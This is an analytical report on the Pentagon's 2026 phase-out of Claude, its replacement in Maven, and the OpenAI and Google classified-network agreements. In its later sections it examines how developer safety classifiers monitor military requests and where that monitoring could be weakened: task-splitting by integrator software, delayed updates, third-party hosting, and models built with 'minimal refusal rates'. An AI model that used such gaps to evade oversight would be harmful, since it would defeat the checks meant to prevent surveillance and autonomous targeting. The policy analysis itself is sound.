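But the Pentagon could have several suppliers without requiring them all to accept identical terms. It could have used Claude for everything except the two prohibited purposes and used other models for those. By insisting on the clause, it lost a supplier whose model Hegseth had just praised. The best argument for identical terms is that mixed terms are hard to manage in a large system, where an analyst may not know which model produced an answer or what its developer forbids. This is less of a problem when there are only two restrictions and both concern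 unusual activities.

### The case against it

The most serious objection is that "lawful" may be too low a standard for a new technology. Amodei's warning about surveillance illustrates the problem. An analyst reading records one by one can follow only a few people, and some laws may permit this because human effort limits it. A model could combine the same kinds of records for millions of people. If Congress has not considered that possibility, the practice could be lawful even though no elected body has decided to allow it. A developer's ban would at least delay the practice while Congress decides whether to allow it.

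A company has no mandate to fill gaps in the law, as supporters of the clause can point out, but the memo is no substitute for legislation either. It is one cabinet secretary's order, and it removes limits set by companies without replacing them with public ones.

Another objection is that the "any lawful use" clause overrides developers' warnings about reliability as well as their political demands. Engineers routinely tell customers what a product cannot safely do, and a load limit on a bridge is not usually seen as an attempt to control traffic policy. Anthropic presented its ban on lethal autonomous warfare partly as a limit of this kind. Under the clause, the Pentagon could still heed such a warning voluntarily, but the developer could no longer insist on it.

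Whether this is dangerous depends on how well the Pentagon checks the models itself. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a procurement-law critique of the memo, argues that the clause shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government just as it is losing the acquisition staff to do so through retirements, buyouts and job cuts. The memo also tells contracting officers to favor "objective" models but gives them no method for measuring objectivity. Hegseth openly accepted some of the danger, writing that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

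The Pentagon has not abandoned its checks. Robert Malpass, one of its senior AI officials, said in April that its test team was working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI, and ChatGPT had to wait past its July date even though senior leaders wanted it on the portal. But certification at Impact Level 5 establishes only that a system handles sensitive data securely, not that a model can tell a soldier from a civilian. Anthropic made lethal autonomous warfare one of its two exceptions because of the risk of that kind of mistake.

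## Replacing Claude in military systems, February to October 2026

Claude was never available on GenAI.mil, so the order to remove it mainly affected military staff who used it on classified networks, through Maven and other software, and contractors that had built it into their own products. The Pentagon says the removal took about seven months, which is the best available measurement of how long it takes to replace a model on a multi-model platform. Palantir had long advertised that its software worked with many models, and the Pentagon had to replace one of them on a deadline, during a war with Iran.

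### What people expected

Early estimates of the work ranged from minutes to a year and a half. In *Scientific American*'s "How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?", a source close to Palantir said, "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." The magazine estimated that the swap itself would take minutes but that retraining staff would take much longer. MeriTalk reported that Michael was also confident of a smooth transition.

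Other officials were less optimistic. Before the ban, a senior Pentagon official predicted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" the military from Claude, then the only AI model on its classified systems. A senior administration official said competing models were "just behind" Claude for specialized government work, which made an abrupt switch harder.

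Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest estimate. He said in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor expected recertification to take months.

The source close to Palantir was estimating the time needed to install a model, while Saunders was estimating the time needed to get permission to use a new system on a military network. The timeline therefore depended largely on whether the Pentagon treated Maven with a different model as a new system or as an old one with a new component. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was more cautious than Michael. He said on March 17 that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic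 Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

### The moving deadline

Hegseth's February 27 announcement gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, implemented the order in a March 6 memo. The memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had the same time to stop using the products on Pentagon work.

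Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) noted that exemptions could let some use continue after the deadline, though Davies promised them only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances".

The deadline itself then slipped twice, as memos obtained for Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reveal.

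| Order | Date | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | February 27 | August 27 |
| First Davies memo | March 6 | September 2 |
| Second Davies memo | April 2 | September 29 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors | July 9 | September 1 |

Davies's second memo was almost identical to the first, but it restarted the 180 days and no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A federal court in California had provisionally blocked the government's measures a week earlier, which probably explains the new wording.

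Passing the order down the hierarchy also took time. The Air Force's version was less than a page long, but the service did not issue it until May 21, when 49 of the 180 days had passed. On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove the products by September 1. Companies that first learned of the requirement from this notice had 54 days to comply, though some had heard earlier.

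Within a month of a mid-July letter that threatened contractors with the loss of their Pentagon business, the Air Force changed its guidance and told them to "stand by" and leave Anthropic's products in place for now. In the update, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the Air Force warned that the guidance could change again with the litigation. A Pentagon official called the pause temporary and the overall ban absolute. Contractors that had promptly obeyed the July letter had therefore removed the products sooner than they needed to.

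### When Claude left Maven

Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs a Marine Corps program called Project Dynamis, said on March 20 that the Marines would not use Claude as part of Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. But two months later, the military was still relying heavily on Claude in Maven for its operations against Iran, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report published on May 25.

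By mid-August, officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon had stopped using all Anthropic tools in Maven. On September 10, Michael told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", Vincent reported. If Bloomberg and the officials were both right, the Pentagon stopped using Claude in Maven between late May and mid-August, roughly three to five and a half months after Hegseth's order.

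The figures for the whole Pentagon are harder to reconcile, because the later one is lower and the share should not have fallen. In August, officials said that close to 100% of the military systems that had used the classified version of Claude now ran on other models. Almost a month later, Michael put the figure at "about 90%" and expected to finish by the end of September.

The officials may have been counting different things. If Claude was in 50 systems and the Pentagon had replaced it in 49, that would be 98% of the systems, but the last one could still account for 10% of the work if it was used unusually heavily. The officials in August may also have exaggerated. Michael's figure is more credible because he gave it under his own name and it made his department's progress look slower.

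The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. 정 (2026) writes in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's report, that the Pentagon had planned to stop by the end of August but needed about two months longer because Claude was in several systems. Counting from the end of August to October 5, the delay was closer to five weeks.

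The account mentions Maven as one place the Pentagon had used Claude, but does not identify the systems that caused the delay. If Maven was one of them, Michael's "months ago" was wrong or covered only part of the system. His statement and the one in August both came from the Pentagon, so neither independently confirms the other. Maven is also a large platform with many separate workflows, and an official could honestly call the replacement finished once the main ones had moved, even if minor ones still used Claude. It is therefore uncertain when Maven's last workflow stopped using Claude.

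Even the latest of these dates is much sooner than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated. But his estimate was for replacing one system with another, and the Pentagon kept Maven and changed the model inside it, so the platform probably did save time. The source close to Palantir may have been right about installation, but installation was a small part of a job that took months. Stanley's estimate held up well, since Bloomberg found the military still dependent on Claude in Maven more than two months after he gave it.

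### Connection and behavior

The connection between Maven and its model was probably the easiest part to replace. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in certain places. The military used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and it had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. With so few connections, it was easier to remove than a component that controls other equipment.

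The software around Claude was harder to replace. Days after the ban, two people familiar with Maven said that it contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. Reuters could not determine how long that would take (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*).

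Maven could depend on Claude in two ways. Programmers had used Claude Code to help write the workflows, and some of those workflows presumably sent requests to Claude when they ran. Software written by Claude Code keeps working after programmers lose the tool, but a workflow that sends requests to Claude needs a new model, and its prompts may not suit that model. The programmers also had to make these repairs without Claude Code, which was popular throughout the Pentagon. One senior official said that losing it had frustrated developers, but added that they should not depend on a single tool.

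A senior official told Bloomberg that in the Pentagon's tests, models responded differently to the same prompt, and that adapting the prompts to each model helped get the best out of it. The invented claims application on Bedrock had the same problem, and its staff had to retest every prompt and rewrite those that failed. How much work this caused in Maven depends on the number of prompts, which is not public.

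Some developers also expected to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. As with the agents on GenAI.mil, moving one to a new model would mean checking its work again, and rebuilding a small agent from scratch may be quicker.

Air Force Times also reported a Pentagon technologist's account that staff were "slow-rolling" the change, or deliberately delaying it, because they were still using Claude to create workflows. Each new workflow added to the work of replacing Claude. An immediate ban on building anything new with Claude, followed by a longer period for moving what already existed, might have reduced that work.

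### Approval and the months without a substitute

When Hegseth gave his order, no other company's model was ready to take over on the classified networks. OpenAI announced a deal for those networks within hours, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with several more companies. But the new models still had to pass security reviews before analysts could use them. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months."

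Staff who obeyed the order before a substitute was ready had to work without one. An official said in March that some tasks Claude used to do, such as searching large datasets, were now being done by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. This disruption seems to have come from approval more than from connection or behavior, because the staff appear to have had no suitable model at all. It would have ended when a replacement arrived, but it could have been serious in the meantime. The official gave no figures, but as a hypothetical example, if a search that took Claude ten minutes took an analyst three hours, an office that ran five searches a day would have lost about 14 hours of work every day.

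The Pentagon nevertheless approved the replacements quickly by its own standards. It had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for Top Secret work, but by September 10, about six months after the ban, Michael was describing how troops used ChatGPT and Grok in Maven. The comparison is imperfect because he did not say at what classification level they used the new models, and the companies may have begun preparing before February. Pressure from the secretary of defense probably also helped, since officials who might have let an application wait for months knew that he wanted Claude gone.

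A model marketplace or an integrator could not have provided this pressure. If the Pentagon had approved two or three models for classified work before the dispute, analysts could have switched models much sooner, and fewer would have gone back to Excel.

### Habits and unfamiliar errors

Many users did not want to give Claude up. One IT contractor said that the Pentagon's career technology staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor considered Claude the best model and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but called the change wasteful.

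Some of this reluctance came from expectations about how the dispute would end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to another developer or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Either choice was reasonable while the case was undecided. The D.C. Circuit heard arguments in Anthropic's case on May 19 but did not rule until September 25, four days before the Pentagon's deadline, and a ruling for Anthropic could have made much of the work unnecessary.

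Kahn was more concerned about people who did switch. Every model makes characteristic mistakes, and experienced users learn which answers to double-check. When the model changes, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and worried about "a slightly heightened risk" of it early in the transition.

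Suppose analysts have learned that Claude sometimes confuses two villages with similar names, so they check every place name in its summaries. The new model gets the villages right but sometimes treats an old report as recent. An analyst who checks the names and finds no error may trust the summary more than before, even though it describes a truck that left the village two weeks ago.

User complaints tend to understate this problem. A broken workflow produces an error message that users can report, but an analyst who overlooks a wrong date does not know there is anything to report. The problem should shrink as people get used to the new model, although a platform that lets users change models often, or changes them without notice, may not give them time to learn any model's weaknesses well. Kahn gave her warning as the phase-out began, so it is a prediction based on how people behave with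 automated systems, not a finding about Maven.

Scientific American expected the change to affect the heaviest users most, because they had built the most customized workflows and knew Claude's faults best. The Pentagon also chose its testers from this group.

### Finding every copy

Before contractors could switch to a new model, they had to find out where they were using Claude. The research laboratory's notice covered all "products or services provided by Anthropic" and its subsidiaries or affiliates. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a contractor may use a program for years without knowing that it sends some requests to Claude. Breaking Defense noted that even taking an inventory and filing an accurate report could be complex.

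Interchangeable models can make it harder for contractors to track where their suppliers use Claude. If a supplier can change the model behind its product by editing one setting, its customers may not notice, and an inventory that is accurate in July may be wrong in August. Interchangeability also makes Claude easier to remove once a contractor has found it. For example, a company that buys a document-search tool may be able to ask the vendor to switch models, but it has to know to ask, and it depends on the vendor's answer.

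Contractors' exposure varied widely. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because, it said, it did not depend on any single language model for any part of its work. The company had reason to reassure investors and the Pentagon, but its explanation is plausible, since a firm that already uses several models has contracts, tests and trained staff for more than one.

Some small firms also acted quickly. Within days of the ban, Alexander Harstrick, a partner at the investment firm J2 Ventures, said that ten of the defense companies it backed had stopped relying on Claude for defense work. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes him as saying that they were "in active processes" to replace it, which means they had started but not necessarily finished. The Air Force needed seven weeks to pass on a one-page order, but Harstrick's account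 suggests that a young company with a few products can begin at once.

### Did the new models work as well?

On September 10, Michael said that the transition had "been great" and that troops who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT in Maven "liked it a lot better" than Claude. He said they also found Grok "way faster than both of them". A month later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without any operational impact. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, and said that application developers choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

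Both men had a stake in this answer. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the case for excluding it, so a bad transition would have reflected badly on his judgment. Palantir sells the ability to change models, and Sankar told CBS that this ability was driving the company's commercial growth. Neither supported his claim with error rates, completion times or survey results in the remarks reporters quoted.

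In early March, the Pentagon began testing which AI models best supported military operations. Twenty-five "power users" from five theater commands, which each run operations in one part of the world, tried models from OpenAI and Google, among others. An official told Bloomberg that some users had expected to prefer Anthropic, but that they resisted the alternatives less than the Pentagon had feared. The official declined to share measurements or interim rankings, although the Pentagon was considering publishing the final evaluation.

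A test with 25 people can reveal obvious problems, but it is too small to measure a preference precisely. If 15 of 25 randomly chosen testers had preferred ChatGPT, the true share among similar users could plausibly have been from about 40% to 80%. The Pentagon also chose heavy AI users rather than a random sample, and they may adapt to a new model more easily than an analyst who has just learned to use the old one.

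The testers also worked on a platform separate from Maven. This was a sensible way to compare the models, since nobody had to rebuild Maven first, but it left out most of the work of switching. For example, it did not test whether a workflow written for Claude would run on ChatGPT.

Michael was also comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with the Claude that troops had used before, and AI models improved quickly in 2026. The troops' preference could reflect the six months between the two models more than the difference between the developers. The reason hardly matters to the troops if they now have a better tool, but it matters for switching cost, because a better replacement can hide the effort of moving to it. An analyst who saves an hour a day with a newer model and spends half an hour a day repairing old workflows is better off, but the switch still requires that half hour of work.

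Sankar's claim is compatible with most of the complaints from March. "Operational impact" normally refers to missions, and the military could have carried out every planned strike while its staff worked longer hours and its developers rebuilt their agents. The people who complained described wasted effort, and none reported a failed operation. Their accounts are also weak evidence of the final outcome, because they spoke within weeks of the ban, before most of the replacements were available. They were anonymous, and some were openly attached to Claude.

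In the same interview, Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day had once taken 50 people two weeks, and that one person could now do it in four hours with AI. These figures compare planning with and without AI, so they do not show whether planners were slower or made more mistakes after Claude was replaced.

Maven's growth is slightly better evidence that replacing Claude did no serious damage. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other military data-analysis systems. The Pentagon probably would not have moved more work onto Maven if the new models had made it unreliable. But it might have done so anyway for other reasons, such as saving money on old systems, and most of Maven's functions may not depend on a language model.

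A convincing test would have given analysts the same past cases before and after the change and recorded how long they took and how many errors they missed. The military could still run part of this test with saved prompts and answers. Without such results, the most reasonable conclusion is that the new models were good enough for Maven's ordinary work by late summer. The stronger claims, that troops were better off or that nothing was lost, rest on statements from people who had a strong interest in their being true.

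### The exception for Mythos

About two months after its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Pentagon had just barred itself from using Anthropic's products, and a former official told The New York Times that "panic set in."

The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, nevertheless got permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the NSA was using it to test the military's defenses and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials argued that flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder to find and fix without Mythos. A recently departed senior official said that giving it up would have amounted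 to "unilateral disarmament". The Pentagon still did not allow Claude to be used for intelligence analysis or writing code.

The NSA's exception is good evidence that the Pentagon did not consider the available models equal for every purpose. The government had publicly called Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, so an exception was embarrassing, and officials had good reason to choose a competitor's model if one would do. The March memo allowed exemptions only where "no viable alternative" existed. It is not known whether the NSA received its exception under that rule, but its arguments would have fit.

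Michael expected the advantage to be brief, and in May he predicted that Anthropic's rivals would release models with "similar capabilities" every month or two. The NSA was still using Mythos in mid-August, but he may still have been right, because an agency in the middle of a test may want to finish it even after a competitor catches up. NSA officials also had an interest in keeping a powerful tool and may have overstated how much they needed it.

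Maven's users had to replace a model they already depended on for common tasks, such as summarizing intelligence reports, that several models do well. The NSA wanted a new model for a task at which few others could compete. An interchangeable interface helps in the first situation but not in the second, where the other models it offers cannot do the job. The NSA exception also complicates the October announcement, because if the agency's experiments continued, the Pentagon had removed Claude from its ordinary systems but was still using Anthropic's technology.

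### Seven months as a measurement

The Pentagon could probably have replaced Claude faster than it did. Officials had until September 29 and finished around then, as people often do with a deadline. Some of the delay came from slow paperwork and staff who hoped for a settlement. If replacement models had already been approved and managers had wanted to finish early, the same technical work might have taken half as long. The Marines decided to do without Claude in Maven by March 20, which suggests that at least some users could stop much sooner, though they may have relied on it less.

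The Pentagon can add a new version of a model from an existing supplier much faster than it can switch suppliers. A Pentagon official told The New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Google already had its contracts and approvals, and users who move between versions of Gemini have less to relearn. Removing Claude took seven months, which suggests that most of the work comes from changing developers rather than loading a new model. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the official was describing one model's arrival and the seven months covered every military system that used Claude.

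The time it took to replace Claude is also a poor measure of what the replacement cost. Saunders called the cost "substantial" and mentioned lost productivity, but did not put a figure on either. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, but that is what the military might have paid for Claude, not the cost of replacing it. An estimate of that cost should include the work of Palantir's programmers, the security reviews, the contractors' inventories and the hours staff spent on Excel. Several of these costs fell on companies, which may absorb them or include them in the price of later contracts.

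Few other customers would face the same conditions. The Pentagon had a large budget, a supplier eager to prove that its platform worked, and several developers competing to replace Anthropic. A small agency with an old application and no programmers of its own might need longer to replace a much less important model, though it would not have to clear the new one for secret networks in wartime.

The Pentagon's next change of model should also take less work than this one. It now has several approved models on its classified networks instead of one, so it has already done much of the approval work. Staff who rewrote their prompts for ChatGPT or Grok have learned which parts depend on the model, and some of them will have kept their test cases. That advantage will last only if they keep using more than one model. If most of Maven's workflows settle on ChatGPT, removing OpenAI in a few years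 could take as much rebuilding as removing Anthropic did in 2026.

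## The OpenAI and Google agreements: developer controls on classified networks

In February 2026, OpenAI accepted the condition Anthropic had refused, agreeing that the Pentagon could use its models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. OpenAI's ChatGPT is one of the models that replaced Claude in Maven. OpenAI says it can still prevent the uses it objects to because it runs its own technical controls around the models. Anthropic, by contrast, had contractual limits on Claude but no technical means of enforcing them.

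Google accepted a similar condition in April and reportedly also agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If OpenAI's approach works, a developer can sign an "any lawful use" contract without giving up control over its model. Whether it works depends on who runs the servers, who sees the requests and who can change the checks, and little of this is public.

### OpenAI's red lines and the wording of its contract

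On February 28, OpenAI published extracts from its contract and three "red lines". It would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

The contract's limits are narrower than OpenAI's red lines. In the extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon agrees not to let the model "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit on high-stakes decisions also applies only where those rules require a person's approval. If no rule requires human control or approval, a use could cross one of OpenAI's red lines without breaking the contract.

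The existing rules may leave a lot of room for such uses. In a July letter to Hegseth about the Pentagon's AI contracts, US Senator Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked how officials decide what is appropriate.

OpenAI says the Pentagon cannot loosen the limits by changing its policies, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The extracts support this for autonomous weapons, since they cite the directive by its date, January 25, 2023. On surveillance, they refer to "applicable DoD directives" without dates, which could include directives the Pentagon has not yet written. An unpublished clause may exclude those future directives.

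The surveillance terms changed within days. The original contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that this wording would not have covered location, browsing and financial data bought from data brokers. This gap mattered because, according to Warren, the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

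On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

This language begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as a reference to laws that the Pentagon itself interprets, not as an independent ban. Tillipman also thinks the word "intentionally" could exempt information about Americans that emerges as a by-product of another task.

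Suppose an analyst gives a model purchased location records for 10,000 phones and asks which phones followed the same route as a foreign smuggling ring. The model lists 60 phones, 15 of which belong to Americans. The analyst did not set out to monitor Americans, so the Pentagon could argue the use was permitted, even though it now knows where those 15 people went.

The doubt about "intentionally" is therefore serious. The other doubt is less convincing, because the amendment also records that the Pentagon "understands" the limit to cover tracking with purchased data. Current law may allow some of that tracking. If so, the Pentagon accepted a restriction that goes beyond the law. The amendment is closer to what Anthropic wanted on surveillance than the phrase "all lawful purposes" suggests. Tillipman thinks the main difference is who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep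 the power to enforce them, while OpenAI's contract lets the government interpret them.

### How the safety stack would handle a request

OpenAI has not publicly described its safety stack in detail, but such systems usually check a request in stages. If the analyst in the smuggling example used an OpenAI model, a classifier might first estimate how likely the request was to involve a prohibited use. The model would then answer or refuse, depending on its training. Another classifier might check the answer before the analyst saw it, and the system could save suspicious exchanges for OpenAI's cleared staff to review.

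OpenAI says that running and updating classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It does not specify whether the classifiers block requests or only record them. Blocking would give OpenAI more control, but every false alarm would stop a legitimate request.

Suppose users send 100,000 requests a day and 20 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would catch 18 violations and flag about 1,000 legitimate requests. If it blocked every flagged request, it would disrupt a lot of lawful work. If it only recorded them, staff would need about 85 hours to review one day's alerts at five minutes each, and they would find the violations only after they had happened.

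OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud and off edge devices, such as computers inside drones or vehicles. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. This is a good argument for weapons that must keep working after losing their connection. But a connected weapon could in principle send requests to a data center, and a planning system could use a cloud model to choose targets for other equipment to strike. Claude reportedly proposed targets during the Iran campaign without running on any weapon. The main benefit of cloud-only deployment is that every request passes through a place where OpenAI could check it.

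The location records in the example might not show which phones belong to Americans, so a classifier could miss the problem just as the model could. But if the system keeps records of requests, a classifier can look for patterns across weeks of them, which a model that sees one conversation at a time cannot do.

Updates are another possible weakness. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers, but the Pentagon may have to approve each update on a secret network, as it did with new versions of Claude. The Pentagon could then delay or reject a stricter classifier, and OpenAI would control only which classifiers it offered.

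Staff with security clearances are supposed to provide further assurance. OpenAI promises that its engineers will help the government use its models, with safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain, reports that a contract amendment dated February 27 allows OpenAI's engineers to work at combatant commands, which run military operations, and elsewhere in support of combat.

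These engineers may notice a prohibited use, but their job is to help the military use the system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to Tillipman. "In the loop" therefore probably means that OpenAI's staff can see some of what happens but don't approve requests.

If OpenAI's monitoring works as described, it would give the company more information about the military's use of its model than Anthropic had. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. With working monitoring, OpenAI should at least be able to find out whether its model played a part in such a strike.

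### Access through Amazon and Maven

OpenAI described these controls before its models were available on all the clouds the Pentagon might use. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses, when it signed the agreement.

On March 17, OpenAI confirmed a deal to sell its models to US defense and other agencies through AWS for classified and unclassified work, Reuters reported. Its models appeared on the commercial version of Bedrock on April 28, a day after OpenAI and Microsoft revised a partnership that had required developers to use Azure for most OpenAI services, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). On June 25, AWS announced in *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that OpenAI models were approved for unclassified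 work at Impact Levels 4 and 5 in GovCloud.

AWS does the monitoring on the ordinary version of Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that when a classifier flags a request to one of OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps the exchange for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it. AWS does not share the content with OpenAI, and eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing. AWS can suspend a customer that breaks the rules. In April, before OpenAI's closed models arrived on Bedrock, AWS wrote that it might share anonymized classifier statistics with developers. Such statistics might show a developer that requests about violence had doubled in a month, but not who sent them or why.

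If the classified service worked like ordinary Bedrock, AWS rather than OpenAI would run the safety checks and report the results, so OpenAI could not independently verify anything. The documentation does not cover classified regions, though, and the two companies may have made a special arrangement. For example, cleared OpenAI staff could operate the classifiers inside Amazon's classified data centers. OpenAI could also give AWS its classifiers to run, which would preserve any automatic blocking but would not let OpenAI see the traffic itself.

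The sales contract raises a similar problem. In June, AWS listed itself as the seller of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, whereas Anthropic sells Claude there itself. AWS's public terms at the time included OpenAI's usage policy only for OpenAI's open-weight models. An agency that bought GPT-5.5 from AWS would be bound by OpenAI's red lines only if its contract with AWS included them, as was the case for the agencies that bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft in 2023. The Pentagon has accepted limits in its direct agreement with OpenAI, but those might not apply to a purchase from AWS.

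It is even less clear how safety controls work in Maven. Vincent reported that Maven users had access to newer versions of ChatGPT by September 10, but Michael's remarks did not cover whose controls applied there. If Maven sends its requests to servers where OpenAI runs its classifiers, the checks should run whatever interface the analyst uses. But they might work less well, because an integrator's software adds instructions and records to what the analyst types and can split one task into many requests. A classifier might receive a request to sort 200 vehicles by speed with no indication that the next step is to choose which one to strike.

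OpenAI's review of past requests also depends on someone storing the requests. If hosts discard Maven's prompts and answers immediately, as Palantir promises for AIP, OpenAI's classifiers could still check requests as they arrive, but its staff would have nothing to review later.

Enforcing the restriction on intelligence agencies also requires the platform's cooperation. Maven is software for intelligence analysis, and a prompt does not necessarily show whether its author works for the Army or the NSA. Palantir or a Pentagon administrator would have to turn ChatGPT off for the excluded agencies, or at least tell OpenAI where each request came from.

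OpenAI's controls may be in place in Maven and on Amazon's classified servers, but the main evidence for this is OpenAI's general description of its agreement. The company wrote that description before it announced the Amazon deal and before the Pentagon had finished moving Maven to other models.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026, The Intercept published a contract document that seemed to contradict OpenAI's account of its safeguards. According to its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the document lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines them as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates".

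The document is a version of an amendment labeled P00003, which expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement with the Pentagon. On a separate page dated February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government signed an amendment with that label. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the government had not marked the document as a draft.

OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the language in an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the signed contract did not include it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI."

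The records show that the Pentagon wanted such models and that the two sides signed some version of P00003, but not that OpenAI agreed to the phrase. The signed version would settle that question. The lawyer's first answer is evidence against OpenAI, but the lawyer could have been relying on a file that contained the wrong version. The Pentagon's statement only partly supports OpenAI's denial that it ever agreed to such language, because the phrase could have been in a contract that is no longer active.

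The classified agreement of February 27 came three weeks later, so the disputed document is not evidence of its terms. The agreement has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text below it. OpenAI could have agreed to make the models refuse less without accepting the word "minimal".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also describe a model that does ordinary military work without objecting. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help The Intercept prioritize targets for drone strikes, and a military customer would have little use for a planning tool that did the same. A model could also have few trained refusals and still run behind strict classifiers. If OpenAI supplied such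 a model, it would have moved most of its control from the model itself, where safeguards work on any server, to the safety stack, which depends on who operates the service.

### Google's agreement

On April 28, 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that the report came hours after more than 560 Google employees published a letter urging their chief executive to refuse such a deal.

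Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the known terms come from an anonymous source and that the full details are classified. A source also confirmed the "all lawful use" condition to Axios. In a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it supported government agencies on classified and unclassified projects, but the statement did not address the reported restrictions.

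The agreement reportedly requires Google to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* also quotes a passage under which the Pentagon "should not" use Google's system for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

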